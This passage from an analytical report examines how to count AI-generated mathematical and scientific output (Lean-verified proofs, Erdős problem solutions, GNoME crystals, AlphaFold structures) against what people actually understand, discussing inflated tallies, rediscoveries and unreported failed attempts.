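These checks are very reliable, but they cover only the statement as it appears in the file. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean cannot confirm that this statement is the famous problem. A small slip can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. The twin prime conjecture holds that, for every number N, there is a larger number n such that n and n + 2 are both prime. A careless author might instead write that, for every N, there is a number n such that *if*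 n is larger than N, then n and n + 2 are both prime. This version can be proved without finding any primes, because setting n equal to N makes the condition false, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. Lean would accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would remain unproved.

Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. A large part of Lean's value is that this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

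Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important. A short program could generate formal proofs that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on, and produce a million different verified results overnight. The number of verified results is therefore even easier to inflate than the number of papers, unless the analyst counts only results that are new and answer a question somebody has asked.

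### The Navier–Stokes paper and its formal proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can break down is a long-standing question and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to produce the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

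OpenAI published a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for computers to check. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two did not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

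If OpenAI is right, the release contains two proofs of one theorem, and Lean has checked only one of them. A mathematician who works through the paper is then studying the unchecked proof. The checked proof exists as code that few people, if any, have followed in full. An analyst comparing verified results with understood results would count one of each and find no gap, even though the verified proof and the understood proof are different.

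The 42% figure for the October release is the share of main results that have a Lean proof, not the share whose Lean proof follows the argument in the accompanying manuscript. Outsiders took four weeks to publish the Navier–Stokes discrepancy, even though that solution was OpenAI's most prominent result at the time, and hundreds of less famous manuscripts are unlikely to get the same attention. A mismatch hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but a reader who wants to know why it is true is relying on a text that Lean has not checked.

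### The size of one result

In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points, among a given number of points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that grew out of the disproof. A tally of only OpenAI's own theorems would leave out the results in those papers.

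The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is far longer. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread. The generalised version extends it to a family of similar functions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved both while working with Claude, the company's AI model. He posted a four-page statement and a Lean proof of 17 million lines. He did not publish a prose version because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and he considered it unreadable.

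Two independent groups confirmed the Lean proof the next day and declared "full confidence" in it (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). The reviewers ran several different proof-checking programs, so an undetected error would require a bug in all of them (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By 29 November, another team had compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000 and also found the proof correct (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). But by the end of November, no version for people to read had appeared. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

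The compression removed more than 99% of the code without changing the theorem. An analyst who measured machine output in lines or pages would have recorded a 224-fold fall within nine days. The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a poor estimate of how much there is to understand, because it depends heavily on how much effort anyone has put into shortening it.

A proof's length doesn't show how strong the evidence is, either. OpenAI announced in October that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The 18-page disproof belongs in a count of verified results, but this proof doesn't until other people can check it.

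A later result can also imply an earlier one. The October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. That now follows from a later theorem, the full Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The October release also included a claimed proof, in four dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof for any number of dimensions, which, if correct, includes the four-dimensional theorem as a special case.

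Counting theorems as they appear gives four results here, while counting only the strongest known theorems at the end of the year gives two. The weaker theorems may still contain methods worth learning. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in the October proof about the zeta function, but his first impression was that the November proof was completely different. Someone who wants to understand both would have to study two separate arguments.

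### New theorems that use recent ideas

OpenAI had published a smaller collection on 1 August 2026, with ten results by an early version of its Astra model in subjects ranging from sphere packing to cryptography. The manuscript was 249 pages long, and Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean files contained no use of "sorry". The ten results could also be counted as eleven, since the last item settles two separate problems posed by Erdős.

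The original announcement described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Specialists who read the manuscript over the next few days disagreed, and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent mathematical literature without properly citing them.

A copy of the announcement from 4 August no longer includes the sentence about a decade without progress. It describes each result as resolving, or making substantial progress on, "a long-standing open problem", and says that OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs. In October the company promised better citations in future releases. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, thought the October manuscripts he looked at already cited other authors better.

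The effect on the count depends on whether the theorem or the idea has to be new. If nobody had proved the ten theorems before, all ten are new theorems, and the missing citations are a fault in the write-up. If new ideas are counted instead, the two disputed results should count for less, because they rely partly on other people's ideas. Removing them altogether would be too strict. Nearly every human proof also uses earlier ideas, and a rule that excluded all such proofs would leave very few new results on either side of the comparison.

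Missing citations can also make the gap look larger than it is. Suppose human researchers had recently done 80% of the work on a problem and a model completed the last 20%. Counting the whole solution as machine output credits the model with the researchers' work. It also exaggerates how much people still have to learn, because specialists who know the recent papers already understand most of the argument. Checking the proof in Lean would not reveal this overlap with earlier work, since a formal proof is equally valid whether or not its ideas are new.

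The August figures also omit failed attempts. OpenAI says the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing, but Willison noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten successes in ten attempts would be very different evidence from ten in a thousand, even if the theorems were the same.

### From correct results to useful ones

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty of the October manuscripts related to his speciality. According to Infobae, he told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal proof. Another specialist might choose a different seven, and thirty manuscripts in one branch of mathematics cannot represent the whole release. OpenAI withdrew fewer than 1% of the manuscripts for errors, while Buzzard judged more than three-quarters of his thirty irrelevant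 to him. Proving every manuscript correct would therefore do little to reduce the number that a reader like him has to look through.

Formal verification is most useful for the part of the work that takes experts longest by hand. In the invented example in the first section, half of the distinct manuscripts were wrong. Requiring a Lean proof of the right statement would have removed them while using little of readers' time. Someone would still have had to search the literature for earlier versions of each theorem and decide which theorems were worth using.

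A formal proof also lets people rely on a result before anyone understands it, which an unchecked paper does not. Mathematicians have proved large parts of number theory by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. With Alpöge's proof verified, they can drop that assumption from all of those theorems at once. A count of new machine results would include this as one or two theorems but omit the many older human results that have become unconditional.

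## Solved problems: the Erdős list

A count of theorems can include answers to questions that a machine posed for itself, as OpenAI's model may have done for some of its October results. Using a list of problems that people wrote down in advance avoids this. The list AI developers use most comes from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who scattered problems through his papers and letters for decades. He often offered a cash prize for a solution, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or difficult.

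Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023 because he had trouble keeping track of which ones had been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he put a couple of hundred on a website, expecting nobody else to use it. Where Erdős's wording was ambiguous, Bloom chose the most sensible version. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a total of 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, 652 of them unsolved.

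Each solution on such a list answers a question that somebody wanted answered, and a model's operators can't raise the count by splitting a theorem in two.

### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 received credit for solving ten open Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in existing papers. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), list the ten as having "previously published solutions". They also list ten others with published partial progress that the Erdős Problems website had missed.

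A problem stays "open" on the website until someone tells Bloom about a solution, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

Finding an old solution counts toward human understanding, because it makes an existing result easier for people to find and understand. It adds no new result, since the paper already existed. Counting the ten solutions as machine production would therefore widen the measured gap between production and understanding, when finding them should have narrowed it slightly.

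This holds even if everyone who understood the old proof has died. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance until 1900, and its recovery changed their field even though the result was 34 years old. A count of decision-relevant findings could reasonably include such a recovery, because a mathematician about to spend a year on one of the ten problems would change her plans if she learned of the old proof.

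A model can also work out its own proof without anyone realising that the problem has been solved before. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student working with his friend Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of problem 333. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 had also appeared before, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

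When a model proves a result that is already in the literature, it is often impossible to tell whether it derived the proof or remembered it from its training data. The difference matters for judging the model's ability, but neither case counts as a new result.

### From 700 problems to five new answers

Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the website listed as open. AI filtered the answers, then human experts graded the ones that remained (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

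| Stage | Number left | Yield of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Candidate answers after the AI check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that experts could grade | 200 | 94% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 32% |
| Correct for the question as intended | 13 | 21% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 38% |

The overall yield was 0.7%. The AI check saved experts a lot of work, but they still graded 40 answers for every new one, and 137 of the 200 answers it let through were wrong.

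Fifty more answers were correct only for the problem as written. One slip in the wording can make a hard problem easy, as with the miswritten twin prime conjecture. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is still open, is that for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x, where x is a positive whole number. Without the word "positive", it becomes a short exercise. For example, 4/13 = 1/3 − 1/39, and the last fraction can be split in two to give three.

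The last step removed eight of the 13 answers because the literature already contained solutions. A week after posting the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues found that another answer was a rediscovery, which reduced the number of new ones from six to five. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones. Further searching can easily lower the count of new solutions but will rarely raise it. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

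In May 2026, a separate DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems. The website now marks five of these problems as solved, but Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four unambiguous. The fifth depends on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

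### Unreported failures

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and has repeatedly warned against reading too much into those contributions. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing and human help they used, or how close the existing literature already was to a solution.

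The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes an early effort to record failed attempts as well as successes. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, and the successes were mostly on easier problems.

The problems also differ enormously in difficulty, which is why Bloom has criticised the use of his full list as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure, had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website revived them, and could be solved with straightforward changes to known methods. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture (problem 90) and problems 146 and 183, all of which were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

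Tao adds that a solved problem used to be a good proxy for other kinds of progress. Someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique, other researchers took it up, and students learned it. A machine-written proof that nobody has studied brings few of these benefits, although it adds just as much to the count of solved problems.

As with OpenAI's ten results from August, the same number of solutions means more if the model needed few attempts. A low success rate suggests that most of the remaining problems are beyond the model at that budget. The number of attempts doesn't affect the gap this year, because people have the same solutions to understand either way, but it does affect how quickly the gap is likely to grow.

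Failed attempts also matter when nobody has checked the answers. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for another 2%. In 700 attempts, it would produce about 7 correct proofs and 14 incorrect ones, and a reader who sees only those 21 and accepts them all would be mistaken about two-thirds of them.

### A fixed number of attempts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, designed a benchmark to deal with these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

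Even this score depends on the spending limit. Astra's prices weren't public during the test, so Epoch used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out because its true cost was $405, which was over the limit. With a $500 limit, the same run would have scored three.

They then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. It resolved five conjectures at least once.

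| Problem | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments, on a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Most of the other conjectures also had repeated attempts, 172 in total, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Two and five are both correct scores, but for different tests. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

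1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1/3 chance of solving a problem, the chance of at least one solution is 33% with one attempt, 70% with three and 98% with ten. When a company announces only the solution, readers can't tell whether its model nearly always succeeds or needed many tries.

The table also gives three possible counts of output: 14 verified proofs, nine distinct arguments and five resolved conjectures. The arguments differ in strength. Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide at least one of the pairwise sums of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős asked whether it must grow faster. Astra's three arguments show that it grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). For a trillion numbers, ignoring constant factors, log n is about 28, while the three new bounds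 are about 32, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Any one of the three arguments would have been enough to mark the problem as solved.

One entry on the list could also inflate the score. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three conjectures and score three points.

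### The tally so far

Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* reported in February 2026 that AI tools had helped solve around 100 Erdős problems, at first by finding existing solutions and in at least two cases by constructing an original proof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives later figures from Tao's record, which is no longer updated. By 30 June, the record listed 57 problems under AI working alone and 116 under people working with AI. In August, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of the calibre he chose for the benchmark.

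The website's totals provide a rough check. Sawhney and Sellke counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 on 31 October 2025, which leaves 420 solved. By 1 September 2026, 565 were solved and 652 were open. The number solved had risen by 145, but the number open had fallen by only 33, because Bloom had added 112 problems. People and machines therefore closed between 33 and 145 open problems in those ten months, with the lower figure correct if all the added problems were already solved when he added them and the higher if all were open.

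Both figures are below the 173 entries in Tao's record. Some entries may overlap, and others may be partial results or new proofs for problems already solved. The website also lags behind because, as Tao notes, no expert has yet offered to check many of the dozens of AI-generated proofs it holds. These totals predate OpenAI's October release, so the number of open problems may have fallen further.

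In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) looked beyond the Erdős list and searched all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for authors who disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems, 510 of which a language model labelled as fully resolved. The labels rely on the authors' claims, and Jin and colleagues warn that nobody has verified the mathematics.

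The 510 records also don't correspond to 510 old problems. The sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have, appears twice among the 50 oldest, both times as "disproved". The disproof applies to real numbers, but the version for whole numbers is still open, and Bloom included it in the benchmark. At least 36 of the 717 records concern problems posed in 2026, so they lack the main advantage of the Erdős list.

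### Has the pace changed?

In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR tries to measure the rate at which Erdős problems are solved, dating each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom's website cites. The rate rises in 2024 and again in 2026, when the number of solutions attributed to AI increases sharply. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 rise and describes the whole time series as very weak evidence.

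The website's dates would be no better. Bloom warns that they only record when he changed a problem's status, which may be decades after someone solved it. The website's date for Problem 333, for example, is in the 2020s, although the paper that solved it appeared in 1977.

More AI solutions don't necessarily mean more solutions overall, because some people have stopped trying to solve the problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries, since "there is no point anymore". METR counts all solutions, whoever found them, so its total would also reflect any drop in human solutions.

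Progress on other lists has been less dramatic. The Open Problems Project contains 78 problems in computational geometry, and people have resolved 17, mostly before 2011. None of the solutions is attributed to AI, and the pace has slowed. A list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green had 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025. In 2026, AI helped to resolve one problem and half of another, and three mathematicians resolved a third problem. Even if we count the half as a whole, this is weak evidence of a faster pace, because at the earlier average of 1.9 solutions a year, three or more would occur by chance in more than a quarter of years.

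Researchers have aimed AI at the Erdős list more than at most other problem lists, because it is public, easy to search and concentrated in areas that suit language models. The acceleration in solving its problems therefore isn't representative of mathematics as a whole.

Combining lists would give a larger sample, but some problems appear on several of them. Green's problem 44, which AI helped to resolve, is also Erdős problem 1202. METR's tally of AI solutions from the smaller lists doesn't yet include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November. The hypothesis is on the Millennium list, Smale's 1998 list and, as part of a larger problem, Hilbert's 1900 list, so adding the three together would count one theorem three times.

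### Weighting by difficulty

Giving hard problems more weight than easy ones would improve the count, but people may judge a problem's difficulty after seeing who solved it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the solutions from January 2026 as "generally regarded as low-hanging fruit". If the only evidence that a problem was easy is that a machine solved it, machines can never be credited with solving a hard one.

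The weights therefore have to come from information that was available before the attempt. Erdős's prizes meet this requirement, since he set them decades ago. But they reflect importance as well as difficulty, and many hard problems never had a prize. Bloom's selection includes several problems without a prize and leaves out some with large prizes.

The time a problem has stayed open is easier to measure, but it gives too much weight to problems that nobody tried. Counting earlier papers with partial results would correct for this. It would distinguish the unit distance conjecture, which many people had worked on, from a question that had sat unread in a paper since the 1970s. But counting papers for more than a thousand problems would take considerable effort, and popular topics would still score higher than neglected ones of equal difficulty.

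Expert judgement is probably the best available way to weight solved problems, if experts commit to it before the problems are solved. Bloom published a list of the ten most important Erdős problems in April 2026, a month before OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the unit distance conjecture, so the announcement can't have influenced his choice.

His 68 benchmark conjectures are a less neutral sample, because he picked them from problems that AI had not yet solved. He estimates that this excluded three to five problems of similar quality that AI had already solved. Including them would raise the share solved by AI from 7% (five of 68) to between 11% (eight of 71) and 14% (ten of 73).

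A count could also weight each solution by its computing cost, but that cost measures difficulty for one model and varies too much. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 cost between $47 and $271.

Any of these weights could improve a comparison of what machines and people can solve. They are less suitable for measuring the gap, because a hard problem may have a solution that is easy to understand. The Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548), which had been open since 1962, predicts how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. Bloom found Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant", and its main step counts the same set of arrangements in two ways. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and expects mathematicians to need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work. A weight based on prizes or years would be a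 poor guide to which of these two proofs takes longer to learn.

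## Database entries: predicted crystals, protein structures and algebraic implications

Some projects publish their output as a database, which can hold far more items than a list of papers or theorems. Three well-known examples cover 2.2 million predicted crystals, 214 million predicted protein structures and 22 million statements about algebra. People look up the entries they need rather than read the whole collection. Many entries are variants or consequences of others.

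### Crystals that compete with each other

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME proposes crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and uses neural networks to estimate their energy. DeepMind then checks the most promising candidates with slower calculations based on quantum mechanics. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other crystals with the same overall proportions of elements has a lower energy.

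Whether a crystal counts as stable therefore depends on which other crystals it is compared with. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals. When the new structures were also compared with each other, only 381,000 remained stable. They displaced at least 5,000 older crystals that had counted as stable, and later discoveries may displace some of GNoME's. This makes the counts hard to add. The number of known stable crystals rose from 48,000 before GNoME to 421,000 afterwards, which is 8,000 fewer than 48,000 plus 381,000.

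DeepMind used the larger number in the headline of *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, where Merchant and Cubuk (2023) described the 2.2 million crystals as equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Earlier computational searches had raised the number of known stable crystals from 20,000 to 48,000. If that took a decade, finding 2.2 million at the same rate would take 786 years, while finding the 381,000 that remained stable when compared with competing crystals would take 136.

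### New compositions in old structures

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued that even 381,000 was too high. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) proposed three tests for a new material: it should be credible (somebody could make it), novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound) and useful.

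They drew ten entries at random from DeepMind's public list of stable structures and traced each to a structure already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known inorganic crystals. GNoME's versions contained different elements and were usually less symmetrical.

The loss of symmetry comes from the way the calculations treat similar metals. Terbium and samarium have the same charge in many compounds and are almost the same size. In a real crystal, they would almost certainly be mixed at random over the same positions, because heat favours disorder. GNoME's energy calculations are for absolute zero and leave out this effect, so they give each metal its own positions. One entry is a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen. If the two metals mix, it has the same structure as a lanthanum compound known since 1960.

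One structure can produce many entries. Yttrium and the 14 rare-earth elements have very similar chemistry, and 15 elements make 105 pairs, so a structure with room for two such metals could appear 105 times. A chemist looking for new arrangements of atoms would count these as one, while a physicist looking for a particular magnetic property might want to examine all 105 compositions.

Merchant and colleagues report that their stable crystals include 45,500 new structure types, which may be consistent with ten known structures out of ten. The new types could account for as little as 12% of the entries, in which case a random sample of ten would contain none of them 28% of the time. The two teams also judged similarity by different rules. Merchant and colleagues used software to classify structures, whereas Cheetham and Seshadri counted an ordered version of a known disordered crystal as the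 same structure.

In *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims and had deliberately used known structures with different elements. Cheetham and Seshadri thought most of the overall compositions were credible and expected some entries to be truly novel. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. DeepMind counted stable compositions, while its critics wanted to count new structures and compounds with a demonstrated use.

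Cheetham and Seshadri counted no useful compounds on the list, because nobody had shown that any of them did anything useful. They also found 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups together make up 11% of the list.

### How much of the list is disordered?

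Later work supports the criticism about ordering, though estimates of how many crystals are affected vary widely. In *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) report that a machine-learning model classifies 80–84% of GNoME's crystals as disordered, compared with 35% of those in the ICSD. GNoME contains many compounds with four or five elements, which are more prone to disorder, but this does not explain the whole difference. Among compounds with three elements, the model classifies 59–65% of GNoME's as disordered, compared with 35–39% of those in Alexandria, a rival database that Cavignac and colleagues maintain.

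If these predictions are right, GNoME has between 61,000 and 76,000 ordered stable crystals. Alexandria has 175,000 stable entries, fewer than half as many as GNoME, but between 100,000 and 110,000 of them would be ordered. Which database is larger therefore depends on whether we count all stable entries or only the ordered ones. Cavignac and colleagues have an interest in the result, and the model predicts disorder without anyone making the crystals.

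*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) took a stricter approach, searching experimental records for a disordered parent of each crystal. Only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME structures had one. This is a lower limit, because experimenters have not explored most of these combinations of elements. The researchers found plausible disordered parents for many more when they inspected structures by hand. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) also points to widespread disorder. In one group of 45,195 GNoME structures, 39,067 contain at least two metals similar enough in size that they might mix.

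Disordered compounds can still be useful. High-entropy alloys, for example, rely on several metals mixing at random. But a disordered compound may have different properties from the ordered crystal in the database, and a chemist who made it would not have confirmed the entry as written.

### Crystals that people have made

Merchant and colleagues found that experimenters had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted to be stable. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they do not give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. They also add little to the gap between machine production and human understanding, since the experimenters found these crystals without GNoME's help.

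A better measure of GNoME's influence would be the number of crystals that people made because they saw them on the list. DeepMind points to several new caesium compounds as examples, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing company and therefore a weak source for chemistry. Other researchers have used the list as a starting point for searches. *Energy-GNoME* (2024) screened it for materials that might be useful in batteries, solar cells or devices that turn heat into electricity, and produced a shorter list of candidates that still need further calculations or experiments.

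Even after predicted crystals have been made, the number of new materials depends on what "new" means. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 predicted compounds, using data from the Materials Project database and some of GNoME's calculations. Its team reported 43 successes, seven of them partial. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined all 43 and concluded that none was a new material. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* found that two of the 43 were already in the ICSD with the same composition, and found close geometric matches for the rest. According to Helix (2026), the A-Lab team replied that by "novelty" it meant absence from its own databases, which were not exhaustive.

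Some researchers think long lists are the wrong goal. Mingda Li of MIT, whose team generated millions of candidate quantum materials and made two, says "we just need one really good material". Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI can turn virtual predictions into real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight. Schoop told 404 Media that people knew the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already on record. If understanding a crystal means knowing its properties, chemists already had many crystals left to understand before GNoME added more.

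### Proteins grouped by shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. The public AlphaFold database holds more than 214 million predictions, while experimenters have solved the structures of roughly 100,000 unique proteins, according to *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*. Anyone with enough computing power can easily add predictions by running the program on more sequences. Another database, the ESM Metagenomic Atlas, holds 772 million predictions from a different model.

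In *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023) grouped the AlphaFold predictions in two steps. They first grouped proteins by sequence, requiring at least half of the amino acids to match and the matching region to cover at least 90% of both chains. They kept the structure with the highest confidence score from each group. They then grouped these structures by shape, again requiring 90% overlap, and accepted only matches so close that chance would produce fewer than 0.01 of them per search.

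| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Predicted structures | 214,684,311 |
| Groups with similar sequences | 52,327,413 |
| Groups with similar shapes | 18,661,407 |
| After removing fragments: groups with at least two members | 2,302,908 |
| After removing fragments: structures that match no other | 13,012,338 |

The last part of the commonly cited reduction from 214 million structures to 2.3 million has little to do with similarity. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues removed incomplete proteins and counted the 13 million unmatched structures separately. A count of distinct shapes would normally include those that resemble no other, which would bring the total to 15.3 million.

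Many of the unmatched structures may be unique only because AlphaFold predicted them incorrectly. It gives each prediction a confidence score out of 100, and the average was 59 for these structures, compared with 72 for the 2.3 million clusters. The number of distinct shapes under this similarity rule is therefore between 2.3 million and 15.3 million, and a looser or stricter rule would change both figures.

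The choice of unit also affects claims about saved labour. Hassabis's "billion years of PhD time" works out at 4.7 years for each of the 214 million structures. At the same rate, solving one structure from each of the 2.3 million clusters would take 11 million years, about a hundredth of the original claim.

### What a cluster leaves out

Counting a cluster as one item assumes that its members are interchangeable. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues tested this with enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, by checking whether all the enzymes in a cluster belonged to the same detailed class. They did in 40% of clusters whose shapes were loosely similar (a score of 0.5 out of 1) and in 81% of clusters whose shapes were very similar (a score of 0.9). In the remaining 19%, someone who studied one enzyme and assumed that the others did the same thing would be wrong about at least one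 of them.

Small differences between proteins can matter a great deal in medicine. The haemoglobin variant that causes sickle-cell disease differs from the usual form by one amino acid in one of its two kinds of chain. The sequence rule would put both versions of that chain in the same group at the first step. Doctors need to tell them apart, although counting them once would take very little away from a survey of protein shapes.

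Clusters also contain information that no single entry does. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues found bacterial proteins that resemble parts of the human immune system. *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* describes another search, which linked 35 protein regions of unknown function to families that biologists had already characterised. Links like these can improve human understanding of many entries at once, but they don't increase the number of structures counted.

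Estimates of how much is new also depend on the unit counted. About 31% of the 2.3 million clusters had no match among known structures or families, but these clusters were mostly small and held only 4% of the proteins in the database. An analyst could accurately report either percentage as the unfamiliar share of AlphaFold's output.

Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues then looked for possible new enzymes among the unfamiliar clusters. Of these 711,705 clusters, 33,842 had an average confidence score above 90. They took one structure from each of the 33,842 and found 1,707 with a pocket where a small molecule might bind. About a third of the pockets took up more than 40% of the protein, a sign that the predicted shape was not compact and might be wrong. The search reduced 214 million predictions to fewer than 2,000 leads but did not confirm what any of those proteins does.

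### Twenty-two million algebraic implications

The Equational Theories Project had a precisely defined task, so its output is easier to analyse. Terence Tao launched the project in September 2024, and more than fifty people contributed, with extensive help from automated theorem provers. The contributors studied operations that combine two things to make a third, as addition does. A law is an equation that holds whatever values its letters take. The commutative law, for example, is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for the operation. Some operations obey this law, but others, such as subtraction, do not.

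Law A implies law B if every operation that obeys A also obeys B. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the project had determined which of these are true and which are false.

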